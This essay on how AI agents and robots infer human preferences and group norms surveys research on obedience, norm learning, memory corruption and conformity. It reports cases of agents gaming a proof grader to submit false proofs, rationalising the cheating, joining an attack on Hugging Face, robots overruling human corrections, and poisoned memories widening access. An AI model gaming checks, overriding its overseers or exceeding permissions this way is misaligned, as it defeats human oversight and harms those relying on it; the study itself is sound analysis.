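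The method can also miss the problem entirely. In another test, people guided the arm to keep the cup away from their bodies, which wasn't on the list. Some of their paths also happened to avoid a laptop, and avoiding the laptop was on the list. From one of these paths, the arm inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. More varied demonstrations make this mistake less likely, but a longer list raises the risk because it more often includes something that fits.

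The method also can't show whether the list is incomplete or the noisy-rationality formula is wrong. The formula can be badly wrong because it treats every departure from the best action as random. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with consistent biases, such as short-sightedness and optimism. A short-sighted person might take a small nearby reward without noticing a larger one further away, and a robot that expected only random mistakes would conclude that the person didn't much want the larger one. Such robots sometimes did worse than if they had ignored the person's behaviour and kept their prior beliefs.

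If the robot knew the type of bias, it often did much better, even if it had the strength wrong. Biased behaviour can reveal more about people's preferences than perfectly rational behaviour. In a driving simulation, far-sighted drivers made much the same manoeuvre whatever their preferences, so a robot learned almost nothing from watching them. Short-sighted drivers behaved differently depending on how much they cared about speed.

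Some recent systems use more specific explanations than noise. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) keeps the formula but proposes combining it with habits that reflect social norms. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026) describes a robot that infers which actions its partner cannot perform. A partner who ignores an obviously good move may have a sound plan but be physically unable to make that move.

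Even a set of specific explanations may not include the right one. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) acknowledges that its own system, which compares a person's behaviour with a fixed set of strategies, can't identify any strategy outside that set. When the set includes the right explanation but the person's behaviour is ambiguous, the robot can try to get better evidence. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), the robot looks for situations in which people with different goals would do different things next.

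### Orders that the robot can't explain

Bobu and colleagues suggest that an assistive robot could sometimes dismiss a correction it can't explain and carry on with its task. That would be reasonable if somebody had bumped into it by accident. But the person may be correcting for something the robot's designers forgot to include. The robot would then be overruling the only person who knew about the problem.

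Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already analysed this danger in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). Their robot receives an order at each step, uses the orders so far to infer what the person wants, and does whatever it calculates will serve that best. They prove that if its model is right and the person sometimes makes mistakes, the best robot of this kind will do better than one that always obeys. For instance, if a child accidentally switches a self-driving car to manual, the car shouldn't hand over the controls.

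If the model leaves out something the person cares about, the robot will disobey too often. Suppose it can choose among three actions, which score −1, 0 and 1 on both of the features it knows about. No matter how much the person values each feature, the middle action can never be better than both of the others, so the robot will never carry out an order to choose it. But the person may also care about noise, which the robot doesn't know about, and the middle action may be the quietest. If the person orders it for that reason, the robot will treat a sensible order as a mistake.

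In simulations, robots that lacked relevant features obeyed less than they should have, and some did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the correct model, but still did better than the robot that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving robots too many features rather than too few.

They also propose a way for a robot to check its own model. It relies on a robot that uses maximum likelihood, which means it picks the preferences that make the orders so far most probable. Such a robot will obey the first order it receives as long as some possible preferences would make that order the best choice. The check works like this:

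1. The robot obeys its first ten orders without question.
2. For each of the ten, it works out whether it would have obeyed if that had been the first order it ever received.
3. If the answer is no for more than a small share of them, its model is probably missing something, and it goes on obeying.
4. Otherwise, it starts to use its own judgement.

In simulations, robots that used this check did better than those that didn't when features were missing, and no worse when none were. The check reverses the usual presumption by treating orders that make no sense as evidence against the robot's model rather than against the person.

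But the check works only if a correct model could make sense of nearly any order. With ten actions and a single feature, only the actions that score highest or lowest on that feature could ever be best, so a careless person's orders would fail the check even if the robot's model were correct. The check also requires that obeying ten orders be safe, which depends on who gives them.

Even a robot whose model includes the right goal can be impossible to correct. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot who take turns adding blocks to a structure. The robot knows that the person wants one of two shapes. For shape A, the next block has to go at the side. Shape B needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order.

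Suppose the person wants A, but the robot is 75% sure they want B. The person puts a block at the side. A perfectly rational person would always do this if they wanted A and would do it half the time if they wanted B, so the odds of A double from 1:3 to 2:3. The robot still thinks B is more likely, at 60%, so it puts a block on top to complete B. The person had no better move, because putting a block on top would have been evidence for B. The same thing happens whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, however rational it assumes the person to be.

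Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this by having the robot assume that people choose their actions partly to inform it. A person who wanted B would have put the block on top, since that rules out A, so the robot infers A from a block at the side. They mention that a more unusual move, such as placing a block far from the structure, would typically make a robot lose confidence and do nothing. But a block at the side is also a good move for somebody building B, so a robot that relied only on β would get no warning before building the wrong shape.

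## When the rule may differ from what the agent believes

Just as a robot can work out what a person wants by watching them, an agent may be able to work out what a group requires of its members by watching the group. Sometimes it has to. If the police reversed the direction of traffic on the carriageway before James joined it, he could be right about where he is and what the other drivers are doing, and still be the only one breaking the rule.

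A norm is a rule of conduct that a group expects its members to follow and may enforce. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Norms in the Wild* summarises the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people prefer to follow a norm provided they have certain expectations about what others do (empirical expectations) and what others think one should do (normative expectations). On an empty road, most drivers may speed and expect others to do the same, while agreeing that the police are entitled to fine them.

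An observer watching that road would learn how drivers behave, but would learn very little about which rules they expect one another to follow unless it also saw how people react when somebody speeds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes norms as typically visible in regular behaviour that social sanctions and pressure keep in place. An agent can therefore look for a norm in the behaviour, in the sanctions, or in both.

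### Inferring a rule from conduct

*Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020) describes a way to learn rules by watching agents that obey them. The observer works out another agent's goal, lists the ways to reach it, and notes which ones the agent doesn't use. If travellers from Aberdeen to Paris could change planes in London but none ever does, the observer will eventually conclude that there is a rule against it. Earlier methods learned from punishments, which are rare when most agents obey the rules.

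In the basic version, a single traveller who changes planes in London permanently removes the prohibition from the observer's list. This would be correct if nobody ever broke a rule, but in practice one offender could erase a real prohibition. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), which reviews such methods, explains that Oren and Meneguzzi handle violations by counting them and setting a threshold.

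Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2016), in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, use Bayes' theorem instead. For each candidate rule, their agent tracks the odds that the rule exists against there being no rules at all. To allow for violations, it assumes that everyone it observes first decides whether to comply. Those who comply choose among the plans that obey the rule, and the rest choose among all the plans, some of which also obey it.

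Suppose, with invented numbers, that a self-driving car is in an unfamiliar car park with a north exit and a south exit. It believes that drivers may use either, but it considers the possibility that the north exit is closed to them. If there were such a rule, 80% of drivers would decide to comply, and the others would pick an exit at random. The chance that a driver leaves by the south exit would be

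with the rule: 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.9

without the rule: 0.5

Each car that goes south multiplies the odds that the rule exists by 1.8 (0.9 ÷ 0.5), and each car that goes north divides them by 5 (0.5 ÷ 0.1). After nine cars go south and one goes north, the odds are about 40 times higher than at the start. If they started at 1 to 100, the probability that the rule exists is now 28%. If the car had assumed that everybody obeys the rules, it would have concluded from the one driver who went north that there was no rule.

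The result depends heavily on what drivers would do if there were no rule. If 90% of them would choose the south exit anyway because it is convenient, the same ten cars would be evidence against the rule. The nine drivers who went south would be little evidence for it, and the one who went north would count against it as much as before.

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) shows how many false rules an agent can learn from watching others' behavior alone. In a simulated world, three experienced agents collected apples while following up to five norms, such as staying away from apples in other agents' territory. A newcomer watched them for 300 steps and judged 68 candidate rules, using a version of the noisy-rationality formula to predict how agents would act under each. It accepted any rule it considered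 at least 95% likely.

With all five norms in force, the newcomer accepted 83% of the real norms on average, but only 32% of the rules it accepted were real. When the experienced agents followed just one norm, only 6% were. Some false rules came from coincidences. For example, the agents cleaned the river so regularly that it never got more than 55% dirty. The newcomer therefore never saw anyone move when the river was dirtier than that, and inferred that moving was forbidden then. It also accepted rules that largely repeated one another, because it judged each candidate separately and didn't consider whether another rule already explained the behaviour.

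The newcomer was also slow to recognise a norm that was real. The norm required farmers to pay their cleaners in apples, but a farmer could only do so by running after the cleaner, which was difficult. The newcomer often took a failure to pay as a sign that payment wasn't required, and its confidence in the norm averaged only 40% at the end. An agent that sees nearly everyone break a rule should therefore check how hard the rule is to keep before concluding that it doesn't exist.

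In another experiment, Oldenburg and Tan put three learners together without any experienced agents. The learners watched one another, tried out rules and converged on a shared set, but many of those rules served no purpose. The norms arose because each learner took the others' tentative behaviour as evidence that a norm already existed, and acted on that evidence.

### Why sanctions are better evidence than frequency

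Suppose someone in the car park shouts at the driver who left by the north exit. If the rule exists, there is a 30% chance that someone will notice and object. If it doesn't, there is a 1% chance that someone will shout for another reason. The shout therefore multiplies the odds of the rule by 30. The table combines this evidence with the earlier observations, again starting from odds of 1 to 100.

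| What the car has seen | Probability of the rule if both exits are equally convenient | Probability if 90% would go south anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Nine cars go south and one goes north | 28% | 0.4% |
| Someone also shouts at the driver who went north | 92% | 11% |

The shout is equally strong evidence in both columns. Convenience can explain why drivers all use the same exit, but people don't normally object when a stranger chooses the less convenient one. When the exits are equally convenient, the car would need to watch about six more drivers go south to learn as much as it did from one shout.

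Cranefield and colleagues' method uses both kinds of evidence. For sanctions, it includes the chance that someone sees a violation, the chance that an observer responds, and a small chance of punishment unrelated to the norm. Including that small chance keeps the agent from inferring a rule every time it sees someone treat another person badly.

People seem to reason in roughly this way. In *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, Tan and Ong (2019) told American participants about a diner called Bailey and asked how likely it was that people were supposed to return their trays. Participants thought the norm less likely when Bailey left the tray behind, but more likely again when a stranger asked Bailey to return it. Their judgements about littering were similar. A model in which people act on both norms and their own desires predicted their answers well, with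 correlations of 0.94 for trays and 0.93 for litter. A model with norms but no desires did much worse (0.38 and 0.46), presumably because it included no good reason for someone to break a rule that did exist.

Silence after a violation is also evidence against the rule, but its strength depends on whether anyone could have reacted. In the car park, silence would multiply the odds of the rule by 0.7 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.71. If an attendant objected to 99% of violations, the factor would be about 0.01, which is strong evidence against the rule. In an empty car park with no cameras, silence would leave the odds almost unchanged.

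A sanction also shows only what the people who impose it want to enforce. Suppose the members of a cartel stop trading with any seller who cuts prices. An agent could correctly infer that the group has a norm against low prices, but following that norm would still break the law. To learn what the law requires, the agent would have to see what a court or regulator punishes.

### Whether language models can learn a new rule

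Language models already know many norms from training, so testing whether they can infer one requires rules they can't have seen before. In *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a newcomer enters a simulated place such as a café or a clothing shop, where five to nine other agents follow an arbitrary rule. The 50 rules concern where agents may go, how or when they may move, how they queue, and who gets which seat or door. An agent that breaks the rule can still complete its move, but a red X then appears on it for everyone to see.

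The newcomer spends 200 steps watching, acting and updating a written belief about the rule. Li and colleagues then freeze that belief and give the newcomer new tasks, both in the same layout and in one it hasn't seen. It succeeds only if it completes the task without any violations.

| Newcomer | Success in the same layout | Success in a new layout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
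| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, after researchers told it the rule | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human performance on each rule | 88.0% | 88.0% |

The human figure shows that people can solve the tasks, but it overstates how well a typical person would do because it includes only the best result for each of 25 rules. The large gain when GPT-5.6 Sol knew the rule is more informative, because it shows that the model could usually obey a rule but often failed to discover it.

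The models learned most from being penalised themselves, less from seeing others penalised, and almost nothing from seeing others behave correctly. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that agents mustn't come within a distance of six of anyone from another social group. It kept this belief from step 40 to step 96, even though it saw other agents break the supposed rule 173 times in that period without a penalty. It changed its mind only after it was penalised for one of its own moves.

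According to GPT-5.6 Sol's understanding of the rule, almost everyone it watched was breaking it. NormGym penalises every violation immediately, so a single unpunished move that broke the model's version of the rule was enough to show that this version was wrong. Even if the model thought each violation had only a 5% chance of a penalty, the chance of seeing none in 173 independent violations would be about 1 in 7,000. It should have suspected its version of the rule long before step 96.

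In eight communities whose rules GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly, Li and colleagues also gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit. The model never mistook the habit for the rule, and it still scored 100% in six of the eight. In *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), models were much worse at telling rules from habits.

In that study, a newcomer discussed difficult exam questions with two other agents. The other agents shared their reasoning only if the newcomer's message followed a hidden norm, and otherwise replied "No response." The 48 norms included writing more than 400 words and replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". The newcomer ran on a small model, Gemma-3 4B, but another model could edit its messages.

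Even with Claude Sonnet, the newcomer couldn't learn the norm from just a record of recent discussions, and its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30%. It did much better when Wynn and colleagues added a component for inferring norms, though the results varied widely with the model and the type of norm. The researchers then gave individual agents habits that the group didn't enforce. Models that followed the real norm better also copied more of these habits. In one case, the real norm was to include a particular symbol, but the model's written description also required a second symbol and the words "side" and "velmish".

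Copying everything can be sensible for a newcomer that loses its access if it misses the one thing that matters, provided the copying has no downside. Wynn and colleagues therefore limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words and introduced demanding habits, such as writing a sonnet before answering. Accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply for nearly every model, and by more than half for Gemma 4 31B, the best model in the earlier tests. In experiments, young children copied fewer unnecessary actions when copying had a downside.

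It is easier to see what the group enforces in NormGym, which puts a red X on the offender immediately after the move. In *Reading the Room*, the newcomer can infer from a refusal that something was wrong with its message, but not what. Components that compared accepted messages with rejected ones copied somewhat fewer habits, which fits the idea that sanctions are better evidence than frequency. The newcomer could also have left out one behaviour at a time to see whether the others still replied. This is harmless when the rule is about the word "brimble", but an agent shouldn't test whether a rule about patient consent is real by breaking it.

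### When the ban was real

Sometimes the agent's version of the rule is correct and many of the others are breaking it. Google DeepMind found such a case in 2026 while studying how large groups of agents work together. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro had to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in a language that a computer can check. They could post on a public board, message one another, and study every accepted proof in a shared library.

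All the agents had received the same instruction, which Clark quotes in *Import AI 472*: "Your proofs must be mathematically genuine." It warned that the organisers would detect any attempt to bypass verification and give no credit for it. In the first 57 minutes, the agents solved 37 problems properly. Then one found a flaw in the automatic grader that let it pass off false proofs as real. The grader put the false proofs in the library, where other agents found them and learned the method. Within 27 minutes, the group had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

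Nine per cent of the agents used the shortcut without hesitation, and another 5% held back at first but later used it. A further 24% refused to use it and protested. The other 62% never noticed it and kept working on real proofs until no problems were left.

An agent that judged its peers by the newest files in the library would have thought cheating was normal, although 86 of the 100 agents never cheated. The library displayed successful submissions, so a few fast cheaters filled it, while dozens of honest agents with unfinished proofs did not appear in it. The agents were also copies of one model, so the cheaters' agreement was little more evidence than one agent's opinion.

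### The convert's mistake

One convert saw that other agents had submitted false proofs without consequences and reasoned that the threatening instruction "now appears to be a bluff". It was right about the threat, since the organisers had predicted that they would detect cheating and the grader was accepting false proofs. But the instruction also required proofs to be genuine, and nothing in the library suggested that the organisers had dropped that requirement.

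The table uses invented priors to show how an agent could weigh the evidence. It assumes that each cheat would have a 10% chance of escaping punishment if the organisers were enforcing the rule.

| Explanation | Before | After seeing three cheats go unpunished |
|---|---|---|
| The organisers want genuine proofs and are enforcing the rule | 60% | 0.1% |
| The organisers want genuine proofs but aren't enforcing the rule | 39% | 97.4% |
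| The organisers don't mind false proofs | 1% | 2.5% |

Three unpunished cheats almost rule out effective enforcement, but they only lower the chance that the organisers still want genuine proofs from 99% to 97.5%. More unpunished cheats would hardly change that figure, because both remaining explanations predict them equally well. The convert had evidence only that the rule was unenforced, not that cheating was permitted.

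The convert could have argued that organisers who cared would have built a better grader. That would be a reason to give the last explanation a higher prior, but a simpler explanation for the weak grader was that the organisers didn't know about the flaw. The agents had taken nearly an hour to find it, and nobody was reading their complaints during the run. A lack of punishment is almost no evidence about the rule when the people who would punish aren't watching.

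The convert also had contrary evidence if it read the public board, where at least one objector denounced the cheating. Clark reports that the objectors had no way to dispute a claim or remove a false proof, so they couldn't punish anyone. But their protests were still a sanction, and they showed that some members held one another to the rule. The silence of the other 62 didn't mean they approved, because they didn't know what was happening.

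Other converts seem to have cared more about losing than about what the rule was. Each problem went permanently to whichever agent submitted a proof first, so honest agents lost problems they had been working on to cheats. One wrote, "I need to accelerate my cheating speed now!" That pressure helps to explain why agents cheated, but it was no evidence that the organisers now allowed cheating.

### The objector's check

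An agent that couldn't follow one of the strange new proofs might be at fault, because the proof was beyond its ability, or the proof might not be a proof at all. An objector called prover-beta audited the library, decided that the proofs were fake and told three of its peers, "That's why you can't understand their math, there is no math!"

According to The Next Web, another objector, prover-rho, built a file on its own system to test the flaw, confirmed that it worked, and declined to use it. It then posted a public warning, sent the organisers a bug report and quit.

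This was a good check because the result didn't depend on what the other agents believed or how many of them were cheating. If the test file had failed, prover-rho would have had reason to think it had misunderstood the accepted proofs. The check was also private, so prover-rho could run it without breaking the rule or accusing anyone. Prover-rho was already sure of the rule, which was in its instructions, so its only uncertainty about the apparent violation was what the others had done.

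The test showed that the grader would accept a false proof, but somebody had to read a particular agent's file to establish that the agent had submitted one. Prover-rho's public warning named the method, which could have helped any agent that wanted to copy it.

A third objector, prover-phi, concluded that the organisers had planted the problems to test the agents' alignment. The Next Web says it guessed correctly, but the same article reports that the researchers had set out only to study collaboration. Despite its suspicion, prover-phi still cared about the rule, and it asked the organisers to take credit away from the cheats and reopen the problems.

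### How peers change compliance

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, used more controlled conditions to measure how agents are affected by what happens to others. Twelve models acted as a company's purchasing assistant and had to choose a toner supplier. An environmental regulation applied to purchases above $1,000. Suppliers with the certificate it required charged at least $5,200, while the cheapest supplier without one charged $2,800.

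In some tests, the researchers told the assistant what had happened to another company. News of a punishment had a larger effect, and in more models, than news of an escape. When the other company had been caught and fined, Grok 4.1 Fast chose a certified supplier 92% of the time, up from 8%, and Gemini 3 Flash did so 80% of the time, up from 12%. When the other company had escaped an audit, compliance tended to fall, but the drop was statistically significant only for Nemotron 3 Super (41 percentage points) and Grok (28 points).

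These results don't show that the models had changed their minds about what the regulation required. Across the study, the models mentioned the regulation in 96% of the cases in which they chose an uncertified supplier, so most of them knew about the rule and chose the cheaper supplier anyway. But in the tests with peers, the researchers presented the regulation as a fact rather than a command, so some models may have been unsure whether it was binding.

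Information about weak enforcement could have the same effect without any peers. When the prompt said that the company was required to use certified suppliers, Gemini 3 Flash always used them. When the researchers added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, its compliance fell to 34%. A large and likely fine brought it back to 100%. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of day-care centres, in which more parents collected their children late after the centres introduced a fine. The parents seemed to treat the fine as a price. Gemini may have done the same, and an agent that does so will take every report of an unpunished violation as evidence that the expected fine is lower.

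Peer pressure was also far from the strongest influence. Employees who told the assistant that others had got away with breaking the rule, or that everybody broke it, had moderate success with some models. But when an employee mentioned an urgent deadline, compliance with the regulation fell to 9% or less in all twelve models, at least when the fine was small and the assistant had no instruction to resist such requests.

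Peers may influence an agent more the longer it lives among them. Desmarais, in *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds*, reports that the company Emergence AI ran five simulated societies of ten agents each for about two weeks. All five had rules against theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. A society of only Claude agents had no crimes, while a society of Gemini 3 Flash agents had more than 680. A mixed society had 352 crimes, some committed by Claude agents.

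Emergence AI calls this "normative drift". But it ran each kind of society only once, so chance could account for part of the difference. The Claude agents may also have been responding to theft or a shortage of resources rather than copying their neighbours. The experiment still suggests that an agent's good behaviour among copies of itself is a poor guide to how it will behave among different agents.

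*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that when OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, over 90% of the 533 agents then active on a shared message board joined in, although they realised that the attack was out of bounds and unethical. An agent that inferred the rule from what most of its peers did would have got it wrong, even though those peers knew the rule.

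Whether a widely ignored rule still holds depends on who made it. If nobody in a cafeteria returns trays and nobody minds, then on Bicchieri's account there is no norm of returning them, and a newcomer can reasonably leave their tray on the table. But drivers can't repeal a speed limit by ignoring it, and DeepMind's agents couldn't repeal the organisers' instruction by cheating. An agent that sees everyone break a rule set by an authority needs evidence that the authority has changed it. James would have such evidence if he saw police officers directing traffic onto his side of the motorway.

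## Tests of whether language models doubt themselves correctly

If James saw those police officers, he would still have to draw the right conclusion. A tester who wants to know whether a language model would do so has to control both whether the model's own information is sound and whether the others really are breaking the rule.

Suppose an agent polices a marketplace where no seller may charge more than $20 for a certain item. The agent's notes give this limit, but in half of the runs the tester has changed the figure in the notes to $10. The tester also decides whether the sellers all charge $15 or all charge $25.

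| | Sellers charge $15 (allowed) | Sellers charge $25 (a violation) |
|---|---|---|
| Notes give $20 (correct) | Nobody seems to break the rule. The agent should carry on. | Everybody seems to break the rule, and does. The agent should trust its notes. |
| Notes give $10 (altered) | Everybody seems to break the rule, but nobody does. The agent should suspect its notes. | Everybody seems to break the rule, and does. The agent should still suspect its notes. |

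A test has to score both missed faults, where the agent doesn't suspect altered notes, and false alarms, where it suspects correct ones. An agent that suspected itself whenever everybody seemed to be cheating would get full marks on a test that scored only missed faults, and an agent that never suspected itself would get full marks on one that scored only false alarms.

In three of the four cells, every price is above the limit in the notes, so the agent can't tell from the prices alone which of the three it is in. The tester has to give it something independent to check, such as the marketplace's published rules. Otherwise the test measures only which explanation the agent prefers in advance. With altered notes and $25 prices, all the agent's accusations would be correct by luck, so a tester who counted only correct accusations would overlook the fault.

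Researchers have mostly tested one part of this table at a time. For example, the models in the stale-date experiments had outdated information, while the purchasing assistants that were told about other companies' fines had accurate information about the rule.

### Altered memories

In *Don't Lose the Thread*, Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that answers difficult questions by searching the web. It keeps its plan and the facts it has verified in a separate memory. When its context fills up with old search results, it can clear everything except its instructions, the question and this memory. The researchers took runs in which the agent had succeeded, altered an entry in the memory by hand, and checked whether the agent noticed.

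| What the researchers altered | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| The plan, just after the agent wrote it | Adopted the new plan without objection and followed it to the end |
| A fact, several steps after the agent verified it | Often noticed the contradiction, but not reliably |
| A fact that the agent had stored before clearing its context | Never recovered |

The agent could catch an altered fact while the source web pages were still in its context, because the pages contradicted the altered version. Once it had cleared the context, it had only the false version. When a plan was altered, the agent hadn't yet gathered any evidence to check it against.

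Zhu and colleagues give no rates and don't report how often the agent questioned sound entries. An agent that rechecked everything might have caught more of the changes but might also have discarded good facts. Their experiment therefore covers only the row with altered notes and no other agents, and it counts only missed faults.

They say an agent cannot, even in principle, detect a change to a fact from before the reset. That is true if the agent only reasons from what it remembers, but it could also search again. They themselves suggest storing each fact with a record of where it came from, so that the agent can fetch the evidence and check.

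Keeping the evidence in view isn't enough if the agent never goes back to it. Zhu and colleagues also gave Claude Sonnet 4 a six-step puzzle without the separate memory. On its fifth turn, it identified a company in the puzzle as Coca-Cola, when the right answer was Bumble Bee Seafoods. It then spent more than 30 turns looking for a song that mentioned Coca-Cola and fitted the other clues. No such song exists. Every failed search was a little more evidence against Coca-Cola, but the agent never recovered from its mistake and eventually gave up. (With the separate memory, the same model solved the puzzle, though one puzzle is hardly a trial.)

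### How hearsay becomes fact

Ordinary software creates some of the memories that mislead agents. Products such as mem0 and LangMem turn an agent's conversations into short statements of fact for later use. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) reports that when a user casually mentioned that a colleague, Alice, had been promoted to administrator, both products stored the promotion as a fact. A language model that controlled access then approved every request that a real administrator could have made, although Alice only had permission to view things.

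This can happen even when nobody lies. Kwon also wrote conversations in which Alice really had been an administrator but lost the role before she made her requests. When the conversation included the change, both products recorded it and the agent made no mistakes. When the change happened outside the conversation, the agent wrongly approved 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem.

Kwon's tests come closest to filling the whole table, if a request beyond someone's clearance counts as an attempt to break the rule. They include true and false memories, and both allowed and forbidden requests. In one version, Alice was an administrator, but the memory listed her as a viewer. All three models in that test refused her legitimate requests every time. They made James's mistake on a small scale, since she seemed to be overstepping only because their belief about her was false. But Kwon's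 agents dealt with one person at a time, so the tests don't show what they would have done if everybody had seemed to be overstepping.

Kwon compared two possible remedies. One was an instruction not to trust the memory and to escalate any decision that depended on it. The other was a directory where the agent could look up Alice's clearance.

| Memory | No remedy | Instruction to distrust the memory | Directory to check |
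|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Decides correctly | Escalates every decision | Decides correctly |
| Wrongly lists Alice as an administrator | Approves whatever an administrator could do | Escalates every decision | Decides correctly |

With the instruction, all five models had a false-alarm rate of 100% on correct memories. If Kwon had tested only false memories, the instruction would have looked like a complete success. The models could tell correct memories from false ones only when they had the directory, which Kwon made sure was always right.

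The wording of a memory also mattered more than its source. When a memory described Alice as "probably" an administrator, the two Claude models approved none of her unauthorised requests. But four of the five models treated "reportedly an administrator" the same as a flat statement. A false claim that the information came from the "system of record" was also as effective as a flat statement. A label that names a source is therefore weak protection unless the agent can trace it to that source.

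Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, reached a similar conclusion about agents that store their own answers and later read them back. Marking where each entry came from made no difference unless the marks were correlated with the truth. A filter that admitted only entries consistent with the rest of the store made the store worse. Because false entries were already in the majority, the filter left the store about 99% false in every model tested. An agent that checks a belief against its own notes can repeat the mistake of counting copies as independent evidence. The paper also cites an earlier test in which even the best models noticed that a memory was no longer valid only about 55% of the time.

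A memory can also mislead an agent when everything in it is true. Tran, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave*, gave a small Llama model a memory of six film reviews, with the tag "[!]" on every positive one. They then showed it negative reviews with the same tag, to see whether it had learned to judge the tag instead of the review. The model's confidence did not help identify the cases where the memory had misled it. Confidence scored 0.499 on AUROC, the scale Wen and colleagues used to compare doubt with entropy, on which 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

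A method that tracked changes in the model's internal state scored 0.922 in the same test, and between 0.762 and 0.966 across the study's four main tests. But it requires access to that state, and somebody has to suspect the tag and write test cases for it. The result shows that an outsider can detect some false memories, but it doesn't show that the agent detects them itself. Tran and colleagues also found that retrieving more examples from a misleading memory made the problem worse, so an agent that looks through its notes for reassurance may become more mistaken.

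### Telling a model to doubt itself

A developer might try to get the right amount of doubt from a model with a prompt such as "You may be wrong, so check your work." Such prompts often improve a model's answers, but the improvement could come from the doubt or from the checking. *DoubtBench*, a paper by Ahuja, Dwivedi and Kurmi for a February 2027 conference, separates the two.

Programs generated 6,400 puzzles with exact answers, such as keeping track of a changing list or finding a mistake in a log. Six small models each got every puzzle in five versions: with self-doubt wording, with an instruction to check, with both, with neither, and with an instruction to check and be brief. They answered each version twice, once after a plain request and once after a request to show their reasoning. That makes 384,000 responses. Reworded versions of some puzzles added 39,600, for a total of 423,600.

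The main result is the accuracy with both instructions minus the accuracy with the instruction to check alone, in percentage points.

| Model | Plain request | Request to show reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +0.58 | −3.44 | −1.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.58 | −0.27 | −0.92 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.09 | −0.84 | −0.47 |
| Tulu 3 SFT 8B | +1.13 | +0.95 | +1.04 |
| Tulu 3 DPO 8B | +2.52 | +0.50 | +1.51 |
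| Phi 3.5 Mini | +5.31 | −0.14 | +2.59 |

Adding the self-doubt wording to a plain request raised Qwen's accuracy by 12.1 points, and a study that tested only this would have suggested that self-doubt works. But the instruction to check raised accuracy by 15 points without mentioning doubt, and adding the self-doubt wording to that instruction gained only another 0.6 points. The added wording turned 551 wrong answers into right ones and 514 right answers into wrong ones. Any change to the prompt might have changed some of these answers, but there is little sign that the wording made Qwen reconsider specifically the answers that were wrong.

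The self-doubt wording can also have effects unrelated to judgement. In Ahuja and colleagues' tests with a plain request, adding it to the instruction to check raised the share of Llama's responses that ran out of space before the final answer from 4.8% to 10.1%.

The researchers put the same self-doubt sentence in front of every puzzle, whether or not the model was about to get it wrong, and recorded only whether the final answer was correct. This doesn't measure inner doubt, and they don't claim that it does. A model could repeat the language of uncertainty without becoming less confident, or have good reason for doubt that no prompt had mentioned. Other self-doubt sentences might also work differently. The study doesn't fill any of the four cells, because nobody had corrupted the models' information and nobody else was breaking a rule. It does help judge a proposed remedy, since a standing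 instruction to be unsure of oneself looks unreliable on these small models.

### When others disagree with the model

Another test is to ask a model "Are you sure?" after it answers. A model that always gives in will correct some mistakes but also abandon right answers. *Certainty robustness* (2026) therefore proposes scoring both whether a model keeps its right answers and whether it corrects its wrong ones.

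Hu and Qu (2026) measured both in six small open models in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*. After a model answered a question, they either asked it to double-check or showed it six lines that all gave the same answer. In some tests the lines came from a panel of experts, and in others they had no speaker and each line just read "The answer is B."

| What the model saw | Right answers it abandoned | Wrong answers it corrected |
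|---|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% | 7.6% |
| A wrong answer six times, no speaker | 66.5% | 6.8% |
| A wrong answer from six experts | 79.4% | 3.5% |
| The right answer six times, no speaker | 25.7% | 63.1% |
| The right answer from six experts | 15.7% | 78.4% |

Even asking a model to double-check its answers can do more harm than good. If the rates in the first row applied to every model, the request would lower the accuracy of any model that was right more than about 42% of the time, because that model has more right answers to lose.

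The models were also about as easy to mislead as to correct. When no speaker was given, they abandoned 66.5% of their right answers after seeing a wrong one, and corrected 63.1% of their wrong answers after seeing the right one. They abandoned a quarter of their right answers even when all six lines agreed with them, so some of their apparent deference may be instability.

The result for lines without a speaker matters most for agents. Most of the effect appeared without a group, although researchers usually interpret a model's switch to the majority answer as conformity, like that of people who give in to a group. Labelling the lines "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on reduced the effect slightly, to 57.4%. A sentence that appears six times in an agent's logs could therefore influence the agent as much as six witnesses would. Hu and Qu's models had at most nine billion parameters, though, so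 the exact rates shouldn't carry over to much stronger models.

*Who Flips?* (2026) challenged models' correct answers with plausible arguments for wrong ones, and found that the models gave in more often on moral disputes, security studies and professional law than on mathematics. Whether somebody has broken a rule is usually more like a legal question than a mathematical one.

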